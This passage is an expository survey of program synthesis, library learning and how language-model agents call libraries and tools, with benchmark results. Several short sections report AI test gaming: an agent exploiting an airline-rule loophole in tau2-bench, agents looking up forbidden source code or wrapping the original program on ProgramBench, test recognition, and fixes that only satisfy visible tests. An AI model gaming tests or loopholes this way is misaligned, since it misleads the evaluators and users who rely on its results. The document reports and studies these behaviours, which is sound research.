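"Found" means only that the correct program was somewhere in the list. For 23 tasks it was among the first ten, so the programmer still had to read several candidates and pick one. APIphany timed out on the three tasks it didn't solve because their types were too vague. One of them asked for a user's unread messages, but read and unread messages have the same type. The log covered only 30–40% of each service's methods, and APIphany would most likely fail on a task that needed a method missing from the log.

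### Loops, side effects and missing descriptions

A path through a net is a fixed sequence of calls, so SyPet can't write loops or conditions, and Gulwani and colleagues left loops to future work. APIphany's loops can visit the items of a list but can't join them or add them up. FrAngel, a later tool for Java, writes both loops and conditions. As Zhong, Jiang and Khurshid (2025) explain in *An approach for API synthesis using large language models*, FrAngel first assumes that every condition will have whatever result the tests require. Once it finds a program that would pass the tests on that assumption, it searches for actual conditions that produce those results.

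Side effects, the changes a method makes beyond returning a value, are harder to deal with. Mishra and Jagannathan (2022), in *Specification-Guided Component-Based Synthesis from Effectful Libraries*, give the example of a table that must never contain the same string twice. The method that adds a string requires that the string not already be in the table, but its type includes only a table and a string. They asked Hoogle+, a tool guided by types, for a program that takes a table and a string and returns a table. It produced a program that simply adds the string, which breaks the rule if the string is already there.

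Examples didn't solve the problem. If the table already contains b, the correct program has to add some new string instead. An example can show a table containing b becoming one containing b and c, but it can't show that c stands for any string the table lacks.

Mishra and Jagannathan's tool, Cobalt, uses formulas that state what must be true before each function call and what will be true after it. It works backwards from the goal and forwards from the starting conditions. When a partial program fails, Cobalt records why and skips other programs that would fail for the same reason. Given 47 tasks and 251 functions from databases, parsers and data structures, it solved every task in under a minute. It failed on 34 tasks when it worked only backwards and on six when it worked only forwards.

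Somebody still has to write formulas for the library and for the goal. Mishra and Jagannathan used libraries that already had formulas written for formal verification, but most libraries have none. The user has to write the goal formula, which for simple programs was about as long as the program itself. Cobalt can generate programs with conditions but not recursion (functions that call themselves), and it assumes that no two variables refer to the same changeable object, which rules out structures such as graphs.

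*Close is Good Enough* (2025) and *Liquid Tree Automata* (2026) attempt something in between. They use refinement types, which attach a logical condition to an ordinary type, so a function's signature can specify that it returns a list one item longer than its input. This rules out many programs that ordinary types would let through, but someone has to annotate the library's functions, and the example library in *Liquid Tree Automata* has around 300. For the sales spreadsheet, someone would have to annotate pandas and matplotlib before the search could begin, which would take much longer than writing the twenty lines of glue code.

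### Learned guidance and language models

A search also goes faster if it tries likely components first, and a neural network can learn which ones are likely. DeepCoder, which researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge published in 2016, was an early example. It worked in a small language of functions on lists of numbers, such as sorting, reversing, filtering and adding up. The user supplied a few inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the network used these examples to estimate the probability that each function occurred in the program. If every output was in ascending order, for instance, sorting would get a high probability. A conventional search then tried combinations of the most probable functions first and checked each one against the examples. This guided search was often ten or more times faster than the same search without the network.

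The only existing parts DeepCoder used were the functions of its small language. The researchers trained its network on computer-generated programs in that language, and it had no store of other people's code to copy from. In February 2017 the magazine *New Scientist* wrongly reported that DeepCoder pieced together lines of code taken from existing software, and other outlets repeated the error, saying that it copied or even stole code.

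Language models can write working programs without this kind of search. Zhong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the signatures and tests from SyPet's 30 tasks and 90 of FrAngel's. They told it to use suitable libraries but didn't give it a list of components. After an error it could try again, up to three times, unless it repeated the same kind of error. GPT-4o solved all 30 of SyPet's tasks and 118 of the 120 overall. FrAngel, which had half an hour per task, solved 113. Seven of FrAngel's programs passed their tests but didn't do what the user meant, while the researchers found no such case among the 50 GPT-4o programs they read.

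Both sets of tasks had been public for years, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. To check this, the researchers wrote 15 new tasks, and GPT-4o solved all of them. In its two failures on the public tasks, the model ignored the instruction to use an outside library and wrote the logic itself. In one case it wrote its own code to look things up in a structured document, which a single library call could have done, and its version failed the fifth test.

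A model also needs no annotated library, because it has already seen how people use pandas. But it lacks the guarantee that comes with Brahma's method. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) measured how much this matters when the specification is formal by comparing language models with specialised search tools in four areas. One was synthesis from scratch using LTL, the temporal logic in which Lustig and Vardi wrote their specifications. Of 433 problems known to have solutions, the search tool ltlsynt solved 396. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 229 in the better of two output formats, and Qwen, an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor, solved 50. In the other three areas, the search tools also beat Qwen and either beat or roughly matched GPT-5.

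The comparison put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. It had one attempt per problem, while Qwen could keep trying for ten minutes, and in 72 cases GPT-5 reached its output limit before producing an answer. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since. But the result shows that skill at writing ordinary code doesn't automatically carry over to logical formulas.

*Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its tool builds a function piece by piece, using a language model's probabilities for the next piece of text to decide what to try first at each step. The tool abandons a partial program as soon as it can show that no completion would be correct. Suppose the function should insert a number into a list, but the partial program already returns an empty list whenever the input list is empty. No completion can add the missing number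 to that output, so the tool abandons the program. The tool also uses algebraic laws to avoid trying two programs that are written differently but always behave the same.

Using a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the combination solved 30 of 32 problems, many of which the earlier tools couldn't have solved because the answer is a recursive function. The same model solved none alone, and three when the tool enforced only correct grammar. The best version of the search without a model solved 22. All 30 solutions have proofs. The prover found 17 of them automatically, and the other 13 needed manual work. Egolf and Tripakis want to get more out of small models that people can run themselves, and say they aren't trying to compete with the strongest commercial models.

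Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis*, use ideas from component search to repair a model's mistakes. In their example, the program should reduce a British address to its street and postcode, but the model's first attempt leaves the town in. The tool keeps the attempt's first step, which splits the address at the commas, and runs it on the examples. It then gives the model the easier problem of turning the split pieces into the right output. It can also keep the last step and work backwards, pass the faulty output on for correction, or combine two programs that each handle some of the examples. These methods solved about 30% of the hard tasks that the model had failed even after reflecting on its own errors.

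### Libraries that grow from solved programs

All of these tools start with an existing library. A library-learning system builds its own by finding code that recurs in its solutions to earlier problems and turning that code into new functions. Suppose a language has ten basic functions and the program we need is a chain of ten function calls. There are 10¹⁰ possible chains. If a learned function matches five consecutive steps in the program, the program becomes a chain of six with eleven choices at each step, and there are only about 1.8 million of those. A learned function that the program doesn't use slows the search, because the chain stays at ten steps with eleven choices each, which raises the number of candidates to about 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

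A group led by Kevin Ellis published DreamCoder in 2021. According to *VeriBase* (2026), which builds libraries of theorems for software verification, DreamCoder repeats a cycle in which it solves tasks, rewrites its successful programs to extract shared components, and trains a neural network to guide the next round of search. Later components can build on earlier ones. For example, on a set of physics formulas, DreamCoder first built basic vector operations and then used them to express Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

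Extracting the common components was the slow part, and a later system, Stitch, made it much faster. *ReLay* (2026), which applies the method to chip design, explains how the search works. A candidate function is a pattern with holes. If one program emails a chart of sales to the accountant and another emails a chart of stock to the manager, both fit the pattern "email a chart of ___ to ___", and the two holes become the new function's parameters. The search starts from the most general pattern, in which every argument is a hole, and makes it more specific one hole at a time. At each stage it counts how often the pattern occurs in the collection. The aim is to find the function that would shorten the collection most, which requires balancing a pattern's length against its frequency. Stitch's developers reported that it ran between a thousand and ten thousand times faster than DreamCoder's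 procedure and used about a hundredth of the memory.

LILO (2023) added a language model, which writes candidate programs for Stitch to compress, then names and describes each new function Stitch extracts. The descriptions matter because Stitch gives its functions meaningless labels, and a model makes poor use of a function when nothing indicates what it does. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in editing text, reasoning about scenes and drawing figures. ReGAL (2024) uses a language model for the extraction too. The model rewrites existing programs to share helper functions and runs them to check that they still work. With ReGAL's functions available, the open model CodeLlama-13B gained 11.5 percentage points in accuracy on drawing tasks, 26.1 on questions about dates and 8.1 in a text game.

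### Whether systems reuse what they learn

Accuracy figures like ReGAL's can't show why a system improved. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted how often two other systems with reported gains in mathematics used their libraries.

LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and saves lemmas (small proved results) for later problems, and it had accumulated more than 20,000 of them. In the published logs of the problems it solved, 1,233 lemmas appeared in the prompt for the successful attempt. One of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Counting lemmas that kept their name but changed their content raises the total only to six.

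TroVE writes Python functions while it works through word problems. For each problem it generates 15 solutions, a third of which must use the library, and takes the most common answer. After 3,201 test questions, it had 15 functions of its own. It reused two of them in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether reuse produced the gains by making it impossible. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate, empty library for each problem, and it solved only one problem fewer than the original. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but kept the 15 attempts per problem, it did better than the original in three of the four subjects they tried. They conclude that the gains came mainly from the systems correcting their own errors and taking a majority vote over many attempts.

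The paper's title is broader than this evidence supports. The LEGO-Prover experiment used 12 problems and two runs, and both systems relied on models that are weak by current standards. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the test questions offered little to reuse, because they were too varied and Python's standard libraries already contained whatever the questions had in common.

A follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), again found no reuse. It adds that, to its authors' knowledge, no study of library learning with language models had controlled for computing power. A system that maintains a library calls the model more often than one that doesn't, and the extra calls alone could improve its accuracy. ReGAL's gains could also come from extra calls rather than from its library.

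It applies less to Stitch, which chooses functions by how much they shorten existing programs. Turning a pattern that occurs only once into a function doesn't shorten them, so every function Stitch adds has several uses in the programs it came from. We can still only guess whether the next program will need it. McIlroy's component makers would have faced the same problem, but they could have asked their customers what they needed.

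## How well language models call libraries and tools

The tasks that GPT-4o solved in the comparison with SyPet and FrAngel need only short programs. Everyday code often combines several libraries, as the sales program does, and one incorrect call can make the result wrong.

BigCodeBench, published in 2024, tests how well models write code that calls libraries. Its 1,140 tasks draw on 139 Python libraries. A task might ask for a function that reads a file of sales, adds them up by month and returns a table and a chart. The model receives the function's name, its inputs and a detailed description of its output. A variant of the benchmark gives only a short instruction, closer to what a user would type. Each task has five or six tests on average, which run the function and check what it returns, so a solution with the right totals but the wrong chart title can fail. The best model at the time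 passed about 60% of the tasks, compared with 97% for human programmers.

BigCodeBench runs every solution with the same library versions, so it can't measure whether a model can write code for the versions a particular firm has installed.

### Calls that stop working

Suppose the sales program keeps old sales in one pandas table and this week's in another. In pandas 1.5, either of these lines joins them:

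```python
sales = sales.append(new_rows)
sales = pd.concat([sales, new_rows])
```

Version 2.0 of pandas, released in April 2023, removed the first method, so the first line now stops the program with an error. The second line works in versions before and after 2.0. A model's training data contains years of code that uses the first line, and nothing in the line shows which version it was written for.

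*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 328 problems built from changes between versions of 26 Python libraries. Each problem names a version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. The researchers chose versions old enough to be in most of the models' training data, so the difficulty is in picking the right form of a call from several familiar ones.

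One problem in the benchmark asks for a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are spread, in version 0.13.0 of the charting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini controlled the smoothing with a setting called `bw`, as earlier versions required. Version 0.13.0 has two new settings for this, and its developers have deprecated `bw`, which means that it still works but they advise against using it and may remove it. GPT-4o mini's answer therefore fails the benchmark's test. That seems strict to me, since the code still works, but reasonable if the test is meant to check whether the code will keep working.

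*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) includes tasks where a model can use either a current library call or a deprecated one that still runs. The most accurate of the specially adapted models solved 26.83% of these tasks when only current calls counted, and 4.88 percentage points more when deprecated calls counted too. Outdated calls therefore explain only a small part of that model's failures on these tasks.

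The benchmark *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs each program under an old and a new version of its libraries. It excludes every task where the generated solution passed under both, which makes the test demanding, but its scores therefore don't measure how often version problems occur in ordinary work. *LibEvoBench* (2026) separates calls that belong to another version of a library from calls that never existed in any version. A single accuracy score combines these errors, although the first comes from outdated knowledge and the second from invention. Models sometimes invent whole packages too, which also creates a security problem.

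### What documentation and test runs add

The strongest models that Misra and colleagues tested in 2025 solved about half of the problems without help. When given the three pages of library documentation that a search ranked closest to each problem, GPT-4.1 solved 58.5%, up from 48.5%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so this gain probably understates how much the right page helps.

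Retrieval can also return the wrong code. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) examines what happens when a system retrieves an outdated version of code from the user's own project. A call copied from that version may no longer work, even if it was correct when written.

Running the code helped more than documentation did. When a solution failed, Misra and colleagues showed the model the error from a visible test and asked for a revision. This raised success on the hidden tests by 11 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 nano rose from 33.8% to 67.7%, higher than the much larger GPT-4.1 scored with the same help.

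Some of the revisions fixed only what the visible test checked. Revising raised GPT-4.1's pass rate from 49.1% to 76.8% on the visible tests, but only from 48.5% to 63.4% on the hidden ones. The error message for the seaborn problem also names the two settings to use instead, while many real errors are far less helpful.

Another experiment compared agents that could search the web with and without a sandbox, an isolated place to run code. The sandbox raised success in eight of nine combinations of model and search service. With one service, it raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4% to 50.0%.

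All of these models are now old, but running code still makes a large difference to new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes a test in which the model looks at pictures of a mechanical part and writes a program that builds it with CadQuery, a Python library for computer-aided design. The score measures how much the volume of the model's part overlaps with that of the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. Fable 5.1 scored 0.437 without tools and 0.843 when it could run code and crop the pictures. Anthropic stresses the value of checking intermediate results by eye, but the comparison doesn't separate that from the benefit of seeing the pictures close up.

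### One tool call, step by step

A model invokes a tool by producing text, some of which the harness acts on. The model doesn't run anything itself. Suppose the firm's owner asks an assistant what a 500-dollar sale on 27 November was worth in euros.

The harness sends the model the user's question and a description of every available tool. For a currency service, the description might consist of the name `get_rate`, a sentence about what the tool does, and a list of its inputs (two currency codes and a date). The model chooses a tool from these descriptions, much as a programmer chooses a function from a library's documentation.

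It then writes a structured request, usually in JSON, a text format for labelled data:

```json
{"tool": "get_rate", "from": "USD", "to": "EUR", "date": "2026-11-27"}
```

The harness recognises this as a request and checks that the inputs have the right form. It may also ask the user for permission. Then it calls the currency service, which returns a rate of, say, 0.80. The harness adds this reply to the text the model is working from, and the model can then answer "400 euros" or request another tool.

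The format check would catch a missing date but not two currency codes in the wrong order. The service would return 1.25, a valid rate for the opposite conversion, and the owner would hear that her sale was worth 625 euros. This is the same kind of error as SyPet's swapped coordinates.

### From Toolformer to a common protocol

Early language models had to learn when a tool would help. Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in February 2023, learned this with very little human labelling. The model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary text. The researchers ran the calls and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. For example, if a sentence reports that 400 of 1,600 people replied, or 25%, a calculator call just before "25%" is worth keeping. They then trained the model on the text containing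 these calls. Because Toolformer produced the examples for each tool separately, it never learned to pass one tool's result to another.

HuggingGPT, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft published a month later, was built around such combinations. ChatGPT divided a request into tasks, picked a specialised model for each from the Hugging Face platform using its written description, and turned the results into an answer. To describe a photograph aloud, for example, the system could caption it with one model and pass the caption to another that produces speech.

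Gorilla, published in May 2023 by a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, focused on writing correct API calls. The group trained a model to write calls to more than 1,600 machine-learning APIs and included retrieved documentation in some training examples, which let the model adapt when the documentation changed. They evaluated one call at a time and did not run it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid this limitation in *The Tool Decathlon*, with a test described below.

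In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting assistants to services. Developers had been connecting them one pair at a time, which takes 100 connectors for five assistants and twenty services. With a shared standard, each assistant and each service needs only one connector, for a total of 25.

Under MCP, a small program called a server offers a service's functions as tools. The harness connects to the server, gets a list of its tools with their descriptions and input types, and passes the list to the model. When the model requests a tool, the harness forwards the request to the server and brings back the result. The steps are the same as in the currency example, but any harness that follows the protocol can use any server that also follows it. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP as the standard way to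 connect models to tools.

The protocol standardises the connection, but the quality of the tools depends on whoever writes the server. Li and colleagues found that many open-source servers had bugs or lacked functions that their tasks needed, so they repaired some and wrote others themselves. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started from 5,588 server configurations in an online marketplace and kept 70 servers, with 527 tools, after removing those that needed access keys and checking that the rest worked. McIlroy's catalogue of components now existed in a form that a machine could search, but users still had to test the components.

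### Single calls or a script

Suppose the sales file contains 60 different combinations of currency and date. A model that uses structured calls must request 60 exchange rates. It may be able to request several at once, but every rate passes through its context (the text it works from), and it has to match each one to the right sales. If the model instead writes a script that looks up the rates in a loop, converts the amounts and prints the total, it only has to read the total.

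The script is glue code, so this approach brings tool use back towards ordinary programming. Early evidence for the approach came from CodeAct, a 2024 system in which agents act by writing Python. In tests on 17 models, its reported success rates were up to 20% higher than those of structured requests.

Long tool outputs are one likely reason. Li and colleagues found that about 15% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, included a tool result too long to handle normally, such as the full source of a web page. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, even though many of the tasks were as simple as comparing prices. A script can extract the prices before the model reads the output.

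Structured calls work better when one result should change the next step. If the service has no rate for a Sunday, a model that receives the error can ask the owner which rate she wants. A script does whatever its writer planned for that case, and if it treats missing rates as zero, the total will be wrong without any error. Structured calls also let the harness ask for permission before each action, which matters more for sending emails than for looking up rates. Many agents can use both structured calls and scripts. Li and colleagues, for instance, gave their agents ordinary tools and a way to run Python.

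### Tests of longer tasks

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard grew out of the Gorilla project and began in 2024 with short tests. It compares the function and inputs in a model's request with a correct answer. Some questions have no suitable tool, so the model should make no call. The third version added 800 tasks that take several steps. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 needed an average of 3.8 turns for these tasks, compared with 26.8 for those in their own benchmark.

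Tau-bench, which the company Sierra introduced in 2024, adds a customer, played by a second language model, and a set of company rules. Its 165 tasks take place in a simulated shop or airline, which together have 28 tools. The agent has to work out what the customer wants and change the company's database accordingly. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one.

A correct final state is hard to define when rules leave room for interpretation. In tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow. The model was expected to refuse, but Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket to a better cabin and then changed the flight. Anthropic called this solution legitimate, according to the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), which itself describes it as exploiting a loophole. Whether it counts as a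 failure depends on what the airline meant by its rule.

Li and colleagues designed their benchmark, Toolathlon, to be more realistic. It has 108 tasks that use 32 applications with 604 tools in total, and each task offers between 28 and 128 tools. In one task, the agent must find homework submissions in an email inbox, run each student's program and enter a grade of 10 or 0 in the course software. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. The instructions are often vague, as real ones are, so the agent may have to infer the right format from existing records. After the agent finishes, a script written for that task checks the state of the applications.

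In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues test agents on 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. They never name a tool in the request. Each task offers about 15 tools on average. About four of these are necessary, and the rest are plausible distractions. The correct answer is divided into separate claims, and another language model judges how many of them the agent's answer contains, so an agent can use any sequence of tools that leads to the right facts.

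A task passes if the answer earns at least 75% of the available credit. In an example from Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, a user asks for the abstract of a paper on online advertising and the date and region of her own most successful campaign. The correct answer has five claims, including that three campaigns tied for first place. An answer could miss one of the five claims entirely and still pass with 80%.

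AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is much stricter. It puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications. The agent must search for the right functions, follow layers of company policy and ignore deliberate distractions, and it fails the task if any check of the final state fails.

These scores, in percent, date from autumn 2026:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
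|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | At least 75% credit for the answer | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Correct final state | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| AutomationBench | Every check passes | 26.9 | 31.4 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led MCP-Atlas with 88.1%, but its margin of error overlaps with those of both Claude models. On Toolathlon-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark from June 2026, one task is worth almost a percentage point, so the difference between the two Claude models means little. The Toolathlon figures are Anthropic's own, and its results for two older models were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard, which counts as failures any runs that produced no record.

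Results vary far more between rows than between models. The same model can appear nearly reliable or mostly unreliable at using tools, depending on how many things it has to get right at once. The strict standard applies to the sales report, because a message with only 75% of its figures correct would not satisfy her accountant.

### How agents fail

Few agent failures now come from an inability to write a valid request. Bandi and colleagues had a language model sort about 6,900 failures from 20 models by main cause. Only 36.7% were problems with the tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool, sending malformed input or making no call. The rest arose in understanding the task, deciding when to stop or drawing conclusions from the results. An earlier Scale AI analysis, which used weaker models and different categories, attributed roughly half to two thirds of failures to problems with tools.

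Some models surprisingly often failed to call any tool. OpenAI's o3 Pro was strong at mathematics and programming, yet it made no call in 40.1% of its failures, although every task required outside information. Extra reasoning also gave no benefit on Toolathlon, where GPT-5 succeeded on 30.6% of the tasks at its normal setting and 29.0% when it reasoned for longer. Li and colleagues suggest that exploring more of the environment matters more than reasoning about what the model has already seen.

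Stopping too soon was a related problem. In the advertising example, the model GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a database about construction companies. It then reported that it could find no campaign data, although the figures were in another application that it hadn't checked.

Newer models have nearly eliminated early stopping. It accounted for 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures but only 3.8% of Opus 4.7's, a fall from about 8% of all tasks to under 1%. Yet the overall failure rate fell only from 23.2% to 20.9%. Opus 4.7 kept going but often went wrong later. A quarter of its failures came from combining correct tool results into a wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice than an unfinished answer. By July 2026, Anthropic reported that most of Opus 5's remaining failures on MCP-Atlas were partial, so the typical bad answer now contains some correct facts.

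Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a model's tool calls produced errors and how often it succeeded overall, perhaps because an error message helps the model correct itself. Calls to tools that didn't exist seemed to do more harm, and the leading models made few of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did better on the third of tasks that took the most turns than on the middle third. If every step carried the same risk of error, they would be expected to do worse on the longer tasks.

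### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Tau-bench therefore introduced a stricter measure, the share of tasks that an agent completes on every attempt when each task is repeated several times. In its 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

Li and colleagues and Anthropic ran each Toolathlon task three times. Their published figures make it possible to work out how many tasks a model always, sometimes or never completed:

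| Model | Average success | All three attempts | One or two | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 38.6% | 20.4% | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 65.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.9% | 71.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.6% | 73.1% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.8% | 73.1% | 8.4% | 18.5% |

The 2025 model was tested on the original benchmark and the others on the corrected version, so some of the improvement may come from fixes to the tasks. Even so, the unpredictable middle group has shrunk considerably.

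Opus 5 completed 73.1% of the tasks on all three attempts and failed 13.0% every time. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, those figures would be about 52% and less than 1%. The model therefore either consistently completes or consistently fails most tasks, as Wan and colleagues found for chains of API calls. A few of the tasks it failed every time may be impossible, because Anthropic did not correct some known faults in the checking scripts.

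Retrying can help only with the middle group, and only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. It can also do damage. For example, an agent that emails the accountant and then fails at a later step will email her again when it retries, unless it first checks what it has already done.

Agents are least consistent when they should hold back. CAR-bench simulates a car's voice assistant, and some of its tasks are ambiguous or require a function or information that isn't available. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of the ordinary tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of the ambiguous ones and 48% of those with something missing. The success rate on a single attempt doesn't measure this consistency. GPT-5.2 had a single-attempt rate of 68% and Opus 4.6 had 67%, but GPT-5.2 completed 53% of tasks on all three attempts, compared with 58% for Opus 4.6.

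For a weekly job, the owner can avoid much of this variation by having an agent write the program once. Someone can check the program before it is used, and the same code then runs every Monday. If an agent instead calls the tools itself each week, it has to interpret her request each time, and every report needs its own check.

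## Experiments with and without ready-made parts

Researchers can measure how much ready-made parts contribute by giving agents the same job with and without them. This comparison isn't possible on benchmarks like Toolathlon, because their tasks can't be done without the applications. Several experiments from 2026 come closer. In the first, agents had to write everything themselves.

### Rebuilding programs from nothing

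In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 open-source programs and removed the source code. They gave agents only the working program and its documentation, and asked them to write source code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the web language PHP. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and ten dependencies.

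An agent can run the original program any number of times to see how it responds to an input, but file permissions prevent it from reading the machine code. It can choose any programming language and structure for the new program. It has no internet access, so it can't download packages or the original source. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then check whether the new program responds to the same inputs in the same way as the original.

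In the results published in May 2026, none of the nine models reproduced any program completely. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Models did better on small tools such as fzf, which filters lists, than on FFmpeg or PHP.

Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, so lack of time doesn't explain these results. GPT-5.4 typically used 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all its code in one step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically used 868, at an average cost of $27 per program, but still passed 95% of the tests on only 1.6% of the tasks.

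The first complete solution came within a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had rebuilt one program in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at another. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from the testing company Vals AI, lists a score of 7% for that model, third among 66 models. That would be 14 of the 200 programs. A single agent writing everything itself therefore still could not rebuild most of them.

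The models' programs that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the original programs, and a median of 3 files, compared with 15. They may be shorter partly because they lack some features, since many of them still failed a good number of tests.

A model may also have memorized source code during training, which it could copy as an existing part even without the internet. To make such copying harder, Yang and colleagues reran the test and required a different programming language from the original's. Two Claude Opus models did worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. Memorized code may have helped some models, but this experiment can't show how much.

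### When looking up the source counts as cheating

Yang and colleagues also gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges then read the record of each run, and a majority flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, but the much weaker GPT-5 mini on only 1%. In 79–95% of the flagged runs, the model had looked up the original source code. Models could also cheat by submitting a thin wrapper around the original program.

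These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. What counts as "cheating" also depends on the purpose of the test. A programmer who needed a copy of fzf and found its source online would use it if the licence allowed, and this would normally be called reuse.

Blocking the internet doesn't completely solve the problem. Snorkel AI (2026), a benchmark maker, says the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming the benchmark even offline. On Snorkel AI's own benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognising a test in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that showed these signs tended to look for an existing solution instead of working one out.

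Agents have scored higher on RepoZero, another 2026 benchmark in which they must produce whole repositories (the complete set of files in a software project). *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a pass rate of 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Python-to-JavaScript version. That figure isn't comparable with ProgramBench scores, because a program counts as solved on ProgramBench only if it passes every test.

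### Components that change to fit the program

Jin and colleagues supplied ready-made parts, which ProgramBench takes away. Their system, LEGO, has a library of 1,424 components. Each comes with a description of its interface, everything it needs to run, its own tests and a record of its origin. The median component has 214 lines of code and nine tests. The researchers extracted 871 of the components automatically from public repositories, saved 343 from successful earlier runs and found 210 on the web. They kept only components that worked in isolation.

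LEGO doesn't import these components. It copies them into the new program and has a language model rewrite each one to fit, which makes this a form of adapting. Suppose the task is the sales program. LEGO would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It divides the job into capabilities, such as reading the spreadsheet, converting currencies and drawing the chart.
2. For each capability, it retrieves two candidate components, and a language model judges whether either is suitable.
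3. The model adapts the chosen components. If the spreadsheet reader returns dates as text but the program needs real dates, the model rewrites that part and runs the reader's own tests again.
4. It passes the change on to any component that uses the reader's output, such as the one that draws the chart.
5. LEGO combines the adapted components with new code for whatever the library doesn't cover, then runs tests on the whole program.
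6. If a test fails, LEGO works out which components are responsible and revises only those, for up to five rounds.

To measure the effect, the researchers built a benchmark of 522 tasks from popular Python packages. They deleted a package's code, kept its public interface and tests, and asked an agent to rebuild it. The tests both specify the task and grade the result, so an agent could pass by writing code that merely recognises particular tests. Two annotators checked samples of 120 rebuilt packages for this and found it in 4.2% of those built with LEGO and 7.5% of those built without it.

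Some tests pass even if the package is empty, so the score corrects for them. If P is the number of tests passed, then

score = (P for the rebuilt package − P for an empty one) / (P for the original − P for an empty one)

If the original passes 200 tests, an empty package passes 20 and the rebuilt package passes 110, the score is (110 − 20)/(200 − 20), or 0.5. Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, and a run scores 0 if it doesn't finish or if the tests never use the new code.

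Thirteen models first tried to rebuild the packages without components, but with the ability to run tests and correct their code. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 0.318 and scored zero on 41.0% of the tasks. The average for all 13 models fell from 0.393 on the smallest packages, which have about six modules (code files) each, to 0.038 on the largest, which have about 119. The coding agents OpenHands and Claude Code scored 0.326 and 0.317, so the researchers' own setup wasn't an unusually weak baseline.

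With LEGO, GPT-5.6 Terra's average score rose to 0.513. It scored zero on fewer tasks (18.8%) and fully matched the original on 22.6%, up from 8.8%. All 13 models improved, by 0.147 on average.

### Reuse, feedback and leaked answers

LEGO also runs tests and diagnoses failures, which would improve the results without any components. Jin and colleagues measured these effects separately, using GPT-5.6 Terra throughout:

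| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no tests run | 0.217 |
| Test feedback | 0.318 |
| Test feedback and diagnosis | 0.347 |
| Feedback, diagnosis and components as reading material | 0.354 |
| Feedback, diagnosis and unchanged components | 0.343 |
| Feedback, diagnosis and components with general editing | 0.409 |
| Feedback, diagnosis and individually adapted components (LEGO) | 0.513 |

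Test feedback added 0.101 to the single attempt's score, diagnosis added 0.029, and adapted components added 0.167, a little more than half of the total rise. With up to eight rounds of feedback instead of five, the model cost about as much per task as LEGO but scored lower, at 0.344.

Components helped very little unless the system could change them. Letting the system read them as background material raised the score by less than 0.01, and including them unchanged lowered it slightly. Unchanged components helped on the smaller packages but did increasing harm on the larger ones, reducing the score from 0.135 to 0.060 on the largest. This is probably because the tests call each package through its original interface, which a component from another project would rarely match.

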